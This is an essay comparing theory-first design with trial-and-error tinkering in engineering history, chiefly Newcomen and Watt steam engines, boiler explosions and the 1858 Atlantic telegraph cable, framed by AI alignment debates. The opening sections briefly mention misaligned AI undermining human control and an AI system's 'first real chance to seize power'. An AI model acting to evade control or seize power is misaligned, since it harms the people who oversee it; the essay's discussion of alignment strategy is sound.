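# Principled design and empirical tinkering in the history of engineering

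## What is being compared, and how to judge a winner

Engineers sometimes start from a theory, calculate what should work and then build it, and sometimes build something crude, watch it break, and change it until it stops breaking. Many engineers and historians of technology think that practice usually comes first, and that people find the theory that explains a device only after they get it working. Steam engines, the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858, aircraft, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, nuclear energy, software and artificial intelligence (AI) offer evidence on whether this view is right.

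In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher accepting an award at the NIPS conference, compared the field's current practice to alchemy. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day (Synced, 2017). *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* makes a blunt version of the claim, that engineering artifacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". For example, the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. LeCun's explanation was that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. If that is the reason, theory should come first wherever it points to a valuable device that nobody has built yet, as seems to have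 happened with nuclear energy.

Engineers had made the same claim without AI in mind. The engineer Henry Petroski and the computer scientist Peter Denning took offence at a free T-shirt from the magazine *Science* with the slogan "Aviation. Brought to you by science." In *Your Science T-Shirt Doesn’t Fly* (2016), they replied that it is hard to find any field where the science preceded the engineering. They added that it is also hard to find mature engineering that does without scientific laws, but people who quote the claim tend to leave this out. According to the history site Not Even Past, historians have often remarked that the steam engine did far more for science than science did for the steam engine.

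In an interview with VentureBeat, Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected to LeCun's comparison, saying that the older engineering rested on natural science and deep learning does not. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the present lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". During a debate about nanotechnology in late 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about steam engines. Ngo suggested that the deep principles governing engines were not crucial to building the early ones. Yudkowsky replied that engineers had to understand quantities of heat before steam engines would work, and that "it didn't happen until the math was there".

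Ngo and Yudkowsky cared about steam engines because they work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a misaligned system might undermine human control, or it might act for a user but cause harm the user never wanted (OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment*).

An understanding-first strategy is an alignment plan that forbids deploying a system until a theory, a proof or an account of its workings shows it to be safe. In the version Nate Soares sketched in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), developers could apply for a licence to make a system more capable only once they understood it in full detail.

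OpenAI takes a different approach, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". It releases a system, watches what goes wrong and corrects it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, disagrees. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should not build it until they know how to avoid that.

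People on both sides appeal to history. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how training data shapes AI systems, cites the arrival of earlier dangerous technologies to argue that a shallow, empirical understanding will not be safe enough. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of science, arguing that theory needs a huge base of evidence and constant exchange with practice to make progress. Some writers also use the steam engine to describe how hard alignment might be. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, speaks of a "trivial/steam engine world" in which developers need only train away faults that are easy to detect. Michael Dickens, who quotes Hubinger in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), thinks humanity could easily fail even in that world.

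### Two approaches and a way of measuring

Principled design means choosing a design before building it, because a theory predicts that it will work. Empirical tinkering means building, observing what fails and changing the design, without a theory that predicts the result. Systematic parameter variation means measuring performance while changing one design variable at a time, with or without a theory.

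Take a homemade pendulum clock that should tick once a second, so that the pendulum needs two seconds to swing out and back. A principled designer starts from the formula

T = 2π√(L/g)

where T is the time of a full swing, L is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. Solving for L gives 0.994 metres, and the designer cuts the pendulum to that length before anything has swung. A tinkerer hangs a weight on a string, finds that the clock runs fast, tries a longer string and a heavier weight, finds that it now runs slow, and keeps adjusting. Somebody using systematic parameter variation times the swing at 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 centimetres, always with the same weight and the same small width of swing, and gets about 1.00, 1.42, 1.74, 2.01 and 2.24 seconds. The right length must lie just under a metre. The same person then changes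 only the weight and finds that it makes no difference. The tinkerer, who changed weight and string together, may never learn that.

Engineers also run controlled comparisons on expensive hardware. *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight* (Crowley and Mixson, 1927), a report for the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, describes tests of full-scale propellers of equal diameter on one type of airplane and engine. Four differed in thickness and pitch by even steps. The fifth matched one of those four in everything except its airfoil section, the shape of the blade in cross-section, so any difference in performance between those two came from the section.

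The psychologists Landauer and Dumais, arguing that technology usually advances by trial and error, cite the Wright brothers, who perfected their wings through hundreds of wind tunnel trials and not by calculation from aerodynamic theory. But measuring one wing shape after another in a wind tunnel is much more orderly than building a glider and seeing whether it flies. Whether the airplane counts as a win for tinkering or for science depends on how the wind tunnel work is classified. Treating systematic parameter variation as a method of its own keeps either side from winning by definition. Iterative design, the repeated loop of trying a design, finding its faults and correcting them, also needs its own category, because tinkerers depend on it but people with a good theory use it too.

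Most real projects mix principled design with tinkering. Petroski and Denning point out that Bernoulli's law, which links faster flow in a fluid to lower pressure, cannot produce a wing, because somebody first needs a rough idea of a wing to apply the law to. The Wrights wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for research papers, got little of value, ran their own experiments, and took part of their idea of control from bicycles. Modern AI mixes them too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), though the company puts a lot of effort into principled algorithms and testable predictions. Even Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, asked for both "simple experiments and simple theorems", and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help.

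So it makes little sense to classify whole projects or people under theory or tinkering. It is better to ask, for each decision, what basis the designer had for choosing a particular wing or cable.

### Three things called understanding

"Understanding" is more ambiguous than "design", because people use it to mean at least three things. It can mean a causal account of how a device works, which explains what each part does to the others. It can mean a model that predicts the device's behaviour, whether or not the model explains anything. It can also mean a guarantee that the behaviour will stay within stated limits, though the guarantee may not specify what the device does within them.

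Pendulums show that prediction, explanation and guarantees don't always go together. A table of lengths and swing times predicts a simple pendulum's motion well, and a person can compile it without knowing why longer pendulums swing more slowly. A double pendulum has a second pendulum hanging from the end of the first, with stiff rods in place of string. A physicist can explain every force involved and write down the exact equations, but when the pair is released from high up, small errors in the starting position grow so fast that nobody can predict for long where the lower weight will be. The lower weight can never travel farther from the pivot than the combined length of the two rods, so it is still easy to guarantee bystanders' safety by putting a fence at that distance.

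The fence still depends on the rods holding. If one rusts through, the weight flies off and the guarantee fails. Rust is then an omitted mechanism, an effect that matters in use but is missing from the designer's theory.

Amodei's examples from AI fit the same division. AI models have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but the patterns they find often give biologists no insight. Developers know an AI system's general architecture and training algorithm, much as scientists know the principles behind snowflakes and economies, but this knowledge does not tell them in detail what the system will do. As for guarantees, organisations keep AI out of many high-stakes settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour.

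Once the three senses are separated, LeCun and Amodei contradict each other less than they seem to. Early steam engineers, according to LeCun, lacked a general theory of heat and work. But they did know what each valve was for, because they had put it there. Developers of a language model do not build it from parts whose purposes they already know. A training process adjusts billions of numbers, and the developers then have to investigate what those numbers do. Amodei is referring to this kind of ignorance. Calling it "unprecedented" still seems too strong, because Amodei compares training an AI to growing a plant, and farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing what went on inside the seed.

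Anyone proposing an understanding-first strategy therefore has to say what kind of understanding it requires. Explaining how a system works, predicting its behaviour from theory and proving that it stays within limits are separate achievements, and a developer might manage one decades before the others.

### Four questions to put to every case

To compare principled design with empirical tinkering, we can ask who had a working device first, whose device performed better, whose failed less, and who could predict how their device would behave in conditions nobody had tried. These narrower questions are more useful than "Who won?", which is too vague to settle anything.

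The answers can differ, since a crude device can appear decades before its rivals and still perform much worse. Ngo and Yudkowsky may partly have been answering different questions, because Ngo spoke of early engines, while Yudkowsky's point is easier to defend for engines good enough to be widely useful.

The comparison should count failures in use, relative to how many devices people built and how hard they pushed them. It should not count a tinkerer's broken prototypes, because tinkerers learn by breaking them. It should also consider how much harm each failure does. Dickens observes that when a steam engine goes wrong, the machine breaks and at worst the driver dies, whereas a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. Alignment researchers use the term "first critical try" for the first use of a system in which nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Learning from failure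 can help on that try only through lessons from earlier, survivable failures.

That is why prediction in untried conditions gets its own question. The pendulum formula works on the Moon with a new value of g, but the table of timings is useless there. Even when conditions change less, measurements often don't carry over. Crowley and Mixson found that their propellers were consistently less efficient in flight than model tests had indicated, probably mainly because the tips were moving faster. AI developers meet the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

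A theory does not guarantee protection, though. The pendulum formula holds only for small swings; when a pendulum swings 90 degrees to either side, it takes about 18 per cent longer than the formula predicts. Soares, who wants more theory, makes the same point with Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but would still ruin a mission to send cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Soares sees this as a reason to be pessimistic about alignment, because an AI system with its first real chance to seize power is in a condition that no laboratory test has reproduced.

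For somebody deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system, failures and predictions matter far more than who was first. LeCun's five examples concern only the order of events, so even if all five are correct, they would help that person very little.

Which cases people remember can also bias the comparison. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* that histories of invention exaggerate the role of academic research, because the standard stories grew up around the technologies in which academics played a part. If he is right, the famous cases make theory look more important than it was. Other biases push in other directions. Advocates pick examples that suit their argument, as LeCun did during a dispute. Bridge collapses caught on film are better known than the sound calculations behind thousands of ordinary bridges, and few people write about the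 tinkerers who went bankrupt with nothing to show. Seven well-known cases can show how an approach wins or loses, but estimating how often it does so takes much larger samples of inventions.

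## Steam engines before and after thermodynamics

Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, took its modern form around 1850. By then steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for well over a century. People usually credit the physiologist Lawrence Henderson with saying that science owes more to the steam engine than the engine owes to science, although Ian Ellis, in Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine*, could not find where Henderson said it. The saying fits thermodynamics fairly well, but not the older physics of air pressure, on which the first engines depended.

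### Savery and Newcomen

Thomas Savery, an English gentleman inventor, patented a steam pump in 1698. Steam condensed in a closed vessel, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed water up a pipe into the vessel. Fresh steam at high pressure then forced the water higher. Ferguson explains in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* that metalworkers of the time could not make vessels that would hold steam at several atmospheres. The pump therefore failed in mines, and its buyers mostly used it to fill reservoirs no more than about 30 feet up.

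Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, avoided high pressure. In the engine he built near Birmingham in 1712, steam at barely more than atmospheric pressure filled a vertical cylinder under a piston. A jet of cold water inside the cylinder condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, pulling down one end of a pivoted beam and lifting a pump rod at the other. Then fresh steam entered, the heavy pump rod sank back, and the cycle repeated about 14 times a minute. The pressure difference was only about half an atmosphere, but on a piston 21 inches across that was enough to lift a ton and a quarter. The engine produced about six horsepower.

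All the force in an atmospheric steam engine comes from the weight of the air. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, traces that idea to Galileo, who learned from craftsmen that a suction pump cannot raise water more than about 10 metres. Galileo's followers balanced a column of mercury against the air outside and concluded that the space above the mercury was empty. Otto von Guericke demonstrated how hard the atmosphere pushes on an evacuated vessel. Christiaan Huygens sketched an engine that would use gunpowder to empty a cylinder. His assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with steam, and by 1690 he had published an impractical design for a piston driven by condensing steam.

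Newcomen spent about ten years making a practical steam engine. Papin's design relied on throwing cold water over the outside of the cylinder, which would have allowed only three or four strokes a minute. Spraying the water inside was much faster. Marten Triewald, a Swedish engineer of the time, reported that Newcomen discovered this by accident, when cooling water leaked into the cylinder of an experimental engine and the piston came down so hard that it smashed the bottom out. Ferguson thinks the story may be true, but points out that Newcomen still had to work out from the wreckage what had happened.

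Nobody knows how much science Newcomen had read. Jason Crawford (2018) repeats a story that the physicist Robert Hooke advised him in 1703 to drive the piston by vacuum alone, but Ferguson found nothing in the surviving records about where Newcomen got his ideas. Cohen's argument seems right either way, because someone who had never heard of air pressure would have had little reason to build a machine for making a vacuum. Newcomen took the principle from science, directly or at second hand, and worked out the rest by tinkering.

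### Smeaton's measurements and Watt's condenser

Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all the heat from its coal. Engineers later compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot by burning one bushel of coal. A bushel weighed about 94 pounds, and burning it released heat equivalent to roughly a billion foot-pounds of work, so a duty of ten million means that about 1 per cent of the heat became useful work.

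In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton collected figures on fifteen engines at Newcastle. Their average duty was 5.59 million, according to William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, and the best did more than twice as well as the worst. Smeaton built a small experimental engine and, as Cohen describes, improved it by systematic parameter variation. He had some physics to guide him, since he already measured power as a weight multiplied by the height an engine could raise it in a given time. By Pole's estimate, better proportions alone raised the engine's average duty from 7 million to about 10 million. Smeaton could find the best Newcomen engine this way, but he was unlikely to find another kind of engine because every trial began with Newcomen's layout.

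In 1765 James Watt, the instrument maker at Glasgow College, found a way to make the Newcomen engine use less steam. Two years earlier a professor had asked him to repair a model of the engine that kept stopping after a few strokes. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) traces his reasoning. Watt discovered that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam condensed on the metal until the metal was hot again. Warming a kilogram of iron by 50°C takes the heat released by condensing 10 grams of steam, which would otherwise fill about 17 litres.

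Watt tried injecting less water to keep the cylinder hot, but this made the engine feeble. Water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, so some of the condensed water turned back into steam and pushed against the piston. The cylinder had to be hot to save steam and cold to make a good vacuum. Watt solved this by connecting the cylinder to a separate vessel, the condenser, which stayed cold. Steam rushed into the condenser and turned to water there, so the cylinder could stay hot. Pole reports that Smeaton tested two of Watt's engines in about 1778 and concluded that they did twice as much work per bushel of coal as his own improved engines.

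People still dispute how much Watt's condenser owed to Joseph Black, his friend and a professor at Glasgow. Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting hotter. He believed that this discovery had helped suggest the condenser to Watt. John Robison, who edited Black's lectures, went further and presented the invention as a result of Black's teaching. Crawford also thinks that latent heat led directly to the condenser.

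In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, Watt wrote that he was grateful for Black's conversation but "never did, nor could" regard his improvements as originating there. He listed the facts that had guided him, including two that others had known before Black explained latent heat to him: cold bodies condense steam, and water in a vacuum boils at low temperatures. Black had testified during a patent trial in 1796–7 that Watt was the sole inventor.

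Watt's account is more convincing, because the conflict between needing a hot cylinder and needing a cold one would exist whatever the latent heat of steam was. Knowing the latent heat mainly helped him calculate how much cold water to use. But Watt did rely on science. He measured quantities of heat himself, and he knew from William Cullen's experiments why a hot cylinder spoiled the vacuum. Yudkowsky's claim that steam engines had to wait for the mathematics of heat is therefore about half right for Watt. It is wrong for Newcomen, since engineers had built almost 600 engines of his type by 1769, according to the University of Houston's series on engineering.

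### Carnot's limit

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French army officer, tried to determine how much work any engine could get from heat. Most engineers thought steam pushed a piston as water pushes the vanes of a waterwheel. Carnot extended the comparison, reasoning that heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does by falling from a high place to a low one, and that steam merely carries the heat. As the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* explains, he also wrongly believed that heat was a fluid and that as much of it left the engine as entered. Engineers largely ignored his book. Around 1850 William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), Rudolf Clausius and James Joule corrected the mistake by recognising that an engine converts part of the heat into work.

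Suppose an engine takes in heat Qhot from a source at temperature Thot, does work W, and gives up the remaining heat, Qcold, to something at temperature Tcold. Energy is conserved, so W = Qhot − Qcold. Efficiency is the work divided by the heat taken in:

W/Qhot = 1 − Qcold/Qhot

The best engine is the one that discards the least heat. Carnot's ideal engine is reversible, which means that it can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. If some other engine were more efficient, it could drive Carnot's engine backwards, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot with nothing else powering them. That never happens, so no engine can beat the ideal one. For the ideal engine, Qcold/Qhot equals Tcold/Thot, with temperatures in kelvin, which start at absolute zero. Therefore:

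efficiency ≤ 1 − Tcold/Thot

An engine working between steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 30°C (303 K) can turn at most 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent, of the heat into work. Using steam at 180°C (453 K) raises the limit to about 33 per cent.

Real engines fell far below these limits. The ship figures in the table below are converted from the coal consumption in *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), and the others come from duties in Pole's treatise.

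| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Newcomen engines with Smeaton's proportions | about 10 | 1% |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, average in 1793 | 19.6 | 2% |
| Best Watt engine on record | 27 | 2.7% |
| Typical ocean steamship, early 1860s | 37 | 4% |
| Triple-expansion ship's engine, about 1890 | 124 | 12% |

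The best Watt engine reached about a seventh of the theoretical limit on efficiency for steam at 100°C. The engine of 1890, with steam at a little over 180°C, reached more than a third of its own limit. These fractions somewhat understate how well both engines used their steam, because some of the coal's heat went up the chimney instead of into the steam.

### What builders gained from the theory

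Watt inspected the engine with the duty of 27 million, pronounced it perfect, and reportedly said that nobody could expect further improvement. He had no way of knowing how far it was from perfect. Builders can use Carnot's formula to calculate that gap and to see which changes would raise the limit on efficiency most. Cooling the condenser from 30°C to 20°C raises the limit for steam at 100°C only from 19 to 21 per cent, and rivers are seldom much colder than that. Hotter steam can raise the limit much more, and in a boiler hotter steam means higher pressure.

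Builders without the theory could waste years. Arthur Woolf, a Cornish engineer, wanted to use steam twice, first in a small high-pressure cylinder and then in a larger one. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before falling to atmospheric pressure. The true figure is a little over two, so he made the small cylinder far too small. When the engine failed, he searched the pistons for a nonexistent leak. It took him years of trial and error to build a two-cylinder engine that outperformed Watt's, and its cost and complexity still put most buyers off.

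John Elder, a Glasgow shipbuilder, revived the two-cylinder engine in the 1850s. He knew people who understood the new thermodynamics, and probably followed the advice of one of them, the engineering professor Macquorn Rankine, to surround the cylinders with hot steam so that less would condense inside. Watt had recommended in 1769 that the cylinder be kept hot, but for decades builders insulated cylinders or left them bare as they pleased. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, Elder's ship *Valparaiso* burned 25 per cent less coal than an equivalent ship with single-cylinder engines, though the owners took four years to be satisfied.

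Tinkerers had a better record than this contrast suggests. Within half a century of Watt's visit, Pole wrote, Cornish engineers had raised the duty of their best engines four- or five-fold, which would put them level with the marine engines of 1890. They used high-pressure steam and made many small improvements, all before thermodynamics existed, and they published the duty of nearly every engine in the county so that everyone could see which changes worked. Crawford concludes that thermodynamics is needed to optimise an engine but not to invent one. The Cornish record suggests that builders who measured carefully could get a long way with optimising too. But they could not learn from measurement how efficient an engine could possibly be, and it gave them no reason to consider engines that did not use steam.

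### Diesel's engine

A coal fire is much hotter than the steam it produces, so a steam engine loses most of the available temperature drop before the piston moves. Rudolf Diesel, a German engineer who had studied thermodynamics, wanted to use more of that drop. He first tried an engine driven by ammonia, but even small leaks harmed the workers nearby, according to EBSCO's *Rudolf Diesel*. He then turned to air, because fuel could burn in it inside the cylinder.

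Between 1890 and 1893 Diesel designed this engine on paper from Carnot's ideal cycle. The piston would compress air until it was very hot, and fuel would then burn so gradually that the temperature stayed constant while the gas expanded. According to *The Diesel Engine*, an early engineering paper, the design called for far more air than the fuel needed and was supposed to work without a cooling water jacket. The design was attractive because Carnot's formula gives an efficiency limit of 73 per cent for an engine working between 800°C and 20°C.

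Diesel's plan had a serious flaw. To keep the temperature constant during combustion, he could burn only a little fuel in a lot of air, and the engine would then do hardly enough work to overcome its own friction, which Carnot's cycle leaves out. Diesel worked at the Augsburg Machine Works from 1893 to 1897 and solved a series of problems, partly by testing and partly with more theory. He gave up combustion at constant temperature, burned more fuel on each stroke and added a water jacket. The engine he presented in 1897 had an efficiency of 27 per cent, about twice that of a gas engine, according to *First Diesel engine*.

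In 1912 three people published books that tried to minimise Diesel's claim to have invented his engine. The historian Linwood Bryant, as summarised by the University of Houston, traces the quarrel to Diesel's own view that people invent a device first and develop it afterwards. But Diesel did much of his inventing during development at Augsburg. Still, nobody was likely to arrive at his engine by improving steam engines one part at a time. Theory gave him a good reason to try very high compression, and that reason still held after most of his original design had been abandoned.

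### Learning from exploding boilers

Carnot's formula does not include the strength of the iron in a boiler. Steamboat builders on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure engines because they were cheap, and the boilers often blew up. By one estimate, explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Many people died as others learned from the steam engine's failures, though alignment researchers may use the engine as their example of an easy problem.

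*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire overheated and weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. Boatmen knew that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, but they did not know why. Some engineers thought water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam.

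After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to find the cause. Its researchers built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and they blew up other boilers in a quarry. They found no sign that water decomposed into explosive gas. Adding water to a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure. A slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler just as violently as a sudden one, contrary to what boatmen on the western rivers believed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the experiments. The findings reached few of the people who ran boilers, because only 500 separate copies of the report were printed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Institute's.

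Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The law required inspections but set no criteria for them, and the inspectors' only pay was a five-dollar fee from each boat's owner. A second law, in force from January 1853, set up a federal inspection service, licensed engineers, required safety valves that crews could not tamper with, and capped working pressure. Inspectors also had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

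Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' yearly death rates by their estimates of traffic gives these totals for boiler explosions on the western rivers:

| Years | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 735 | 25 |
| 1839–1852 | 1,557 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 578 | 3 |

The steamboat death rate fell by roughly two-thirds after each law, but only the second law seems to have contributed to the fall. Steamboats were already becoming safer as mechanics improved pumps, gauges and boiler plates, and when Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found that the law of 1838 had no measurable effect. For 1853, extending the earlier trend gives 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles, but the actual rate was 0.22. By 1860 the projected rate was down to 0.37 and the actual rate was 0.22, so the second law may mostly have brought forward improvements that would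 have happened anyway.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have saved more lives than regulation did. One product of that research, the Evans safety guard, used a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer of an overheating boiler. The Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, found that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it a nuisance and a humbug, and had got rid of it by the early 1860s. Langlois and colleagues think the much cruder water test did most to make the second steamboat law effective. A weak boiler filled with cold water would split and leak without scalding anyone, so an inspector could identify it without knowing why boilers exploded.

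## The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858

Nobody could afford to study Atlantic cables by destroying them, as the Franklin Institute had studied boilers by blowing them up. In 1856 Cyrus Field, who had made a fortune in the New York paper trade, and the English entrepreneur John Watkins Brett founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company to lay nearly 2,000 miles of cable between Ireland and Newfoundland, more than six times as long as any laid before. The company had £350,000 in total, and it heard conflicting advice about whether signals would travel fast enough for the cable to make money. William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who had helped to correct Carnot's theory of heat, had a mathematical theory of cables. Experiments by Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon, seemed to refute it.

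### Why a long cable blurs signals

An undersea telegraph cable has a copper wire at its center, insulated with gutta-percha, a natural latex, and surrounded by sea water. When an operator connects a battery to the wire, charge on the copper attracts opposite charge in the water, and the insulation keeps the two apart. Every mile of cable therefore stores charge, and the amount it stores per volt is its capacitance. Current has to charge the near part of the cable before much of it reaches the far part, and the resistance of the copper slows the charging. When the pulse ends, the stored charge takes time to drain away. A short, sharp pulse from Ireland would arrive in Newfoundland long and weak, and the next pulse would overlap with it. Telegraphers called this effect retardation.

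In *The Theory of the Electric Telegraph* (1855), Thomson described the process with an equation:

kc ∂v/∂t = ∂²v/∂x²

Here v is the voltage at time t and distance x along the cable, k is the resistance per unit length and c is the capacitance per unit length. Heat moving along a metal bar obeys an equation of the same form, so Thomson could borrow solutions that Joseph Fourier had already worked out. To see how length matters, measure distance as a fraction of the cable's total length L, so that s = x/L. The equation becomes

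∂v/∂t = (1/kcL²) ∂²v/∂s²

Cables of different lengths now differ only in the factor kcL², which scales time. The current at the far end therefore reaches any given share of its final strength in a time proportional to kcL², a result known as the law of squares.

Suppose the current at the far end of a 200-mile cable reaches half its final strength in 0.02 seconds. A 2,000-mile cable of the same make has ten times the total resistance and ten times the total capacitance, so the current takes a hundred times as long, or 2 seconds.

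Thomson applied the law to a 300-mile cable under the Black Sea that carried no more than five words a minute. An Atlantic cable would be six times as long and so would work at a thirty-sixth of the speed, or about one word every seven minutes. Making it six times as thick would restore the speed. The copper would have 36 times the cross-section and so a thirty-sixth of the resistance, while the capacitance would not change, because it depends only on the ratio between the radii of the copper and the insulation. But each mile would need 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha. The historian Bruce Hunt remarks in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (2020) that few investors could follow Thomson's mathematics, but they could work out what 36 times as much material would cost.

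### Whitehouse's experiments

Brett lent Whitehouse some cables that were waiting for shipment. Each contained several separately insulated wires, and together they gave him more than 1,000 miles of wire to test. He sent pulses into one end and used a moving paper tape to record when current appeared at the other. The table compares the delays he reported in 1856 with those that two simple rules would predict from the delay in his shortest wire.

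| Length of wire (miles) | Measured delay (seconds) | If delay grew with length | If delay grew with length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 498 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| 1,020 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 12.1 |

Whitehouse also found that when he lengthened the wire from 500 miles to just over 1,000, the number of distinct pulses it could carry in a given time fell from 350 to 270. Thomson's law of squares seemed to predict fewer than 90. When he sent the current through three wires side by side, as a substitute for one thick wire, the delay nearly doubled. He called the law "a fiction of the schools". The cable's promoters were delighted (Europhysics News, 2004) and made him the company's electrician that October.

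Thomson replied that the results agreed perfectly with his theory, though he could not yet say how. A month later he had a good explanation. The law of squares describes the cable alone, but Whitehouse's circuits also included batteries that weakened under load and magnetic receivers that responded slowly. A battery's internal resistance does not grow with the cable's length. If it is much larger than the cable's resistance, making the cable ten times as long multiplies the capacitance by ten but hardly changes the total resistance, so the delay grows only about tenfold.

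Whitehouse's three wires were also a poor substitute for one thick wire. Together they had a third of the resistance of one thin wire but three times the capacitance, so the product of resistance and capacitance did not change, and a weak battery would take longer to charge them. A single wire with three times the copper also has a third of the resistance, but its surface is only about 1.7 times as large, so its capacitance rises much less.

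The engineer Fleeming Jenkin later tested the law by watching the current rise from start to finish in 1,006 and 2,192 nautical miles of cable. He published the results in *Experimental Researches on the Transmission of Electric Signals Through Submarine Cables* (1862). The times were roughly proportional to the square of the length near the start of the rise, but not later, partly because the gutta-percha insulated better the longer it stayed charged, an effect Thomson's theory had left out. Jenkin also found that evenly spaced dots, like the pulses Whitehouse had counted, are far easier to send than words. Through about 2,200 nautical miles, he could make out 40 regular dots a minute, but an irregular mixture of dots and dashes would have been readable only at fewer than ten a minute.

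Thomson had also made a mistake. His law was sound, but he had applied it to the speed of the Black Sea cable, which badly chosen and badly adjusted instruments had made slow. He now calculated that the cable should have managed about 100 words a minute. With proper instruments, he thought, an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry 200 20-word messages a day, or just under three words a minute. Whitehouse declared that Thomson had conceded everything he had argued for, and for investors that was nearly true. The two men became friends, and Thomson joined the company's board in December 1856.

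### Choosing the cable and the instruments

They still disagreed about how thick the copper conductor should be. Thomson held that a thicker one would carry signals faster. Whitehouse saw no advantage in it and thought it might make things worse, though he did ask for thicker insulation. Michael Faraday, the leading electrical scientist of the day, also favored thin wires. He had noticed that a thick wire takes more charge, but overlooked that its resistance falls by more than enough to compensate. Several working cable engineers rightly favored thicker conductors, so the dispute was not simply between scientists and practical men.

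Field, Brett and an iron dealer took ten days to recommend a conductor with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile, and they requested no electrical tests in their report. Neither Thomson nor Whitehouse made the choice. Charles Bright, the company's chief engineer, later said he had wanted 392 pounds. Thomson thought the thin cable was a reasonable first attempt for a company with so little money.

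Whitehouse meant to force signals through the cable with induction coils five feet long, which turned battery current into pulses of thousands of volts. At the other end, an electromagnetic relay would record the signals on paper tape. Thomson preferred ordinary batteries and a much more sensitive receiver. In his mirror galvanometer, the arriving current turned a tiny magnet with a mirror attached. The mirror reflected a spot of light onto a scale, so even a faint current moved the spot visibly.

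Thomson's equation gives a reason to prefer his method. Doubling the voltage doubles the current at every moment, but the current still takes just as long to reach half its final strength. Jenkin confirmed this by comparing batteries of 36 and 72 cells. A higher voltage could trip an insensitive relay sooner, but it could not stop one pulse from blurring into the next, and it put more strain on the insulation.

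### A few weeks of service

Field had promised investors a working cable by the summer of 1857. Whitehouse later said that when he asked for three months to test samples, Field answered "Pooh, nonsense". The cable snapped in August 1857 with 335 miles laid, and three more attempts failed in June 1858. On 5 August 1858, two ships that had started from mid-ocean landed the cable's ends in Ireland and Newfoundland.

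Whitehouse's relays hardly worked. The longest complete word one ever received in Ireland was "be". On 10 August the Irish operators tried Thomson's galvanometer instead and read "Repeat, please". Whitehouse posted paper records of the signals to the directors in London. He did not mention that an operator had made them by hand while a colleague called out the movements of the galvanometer's spot of light.

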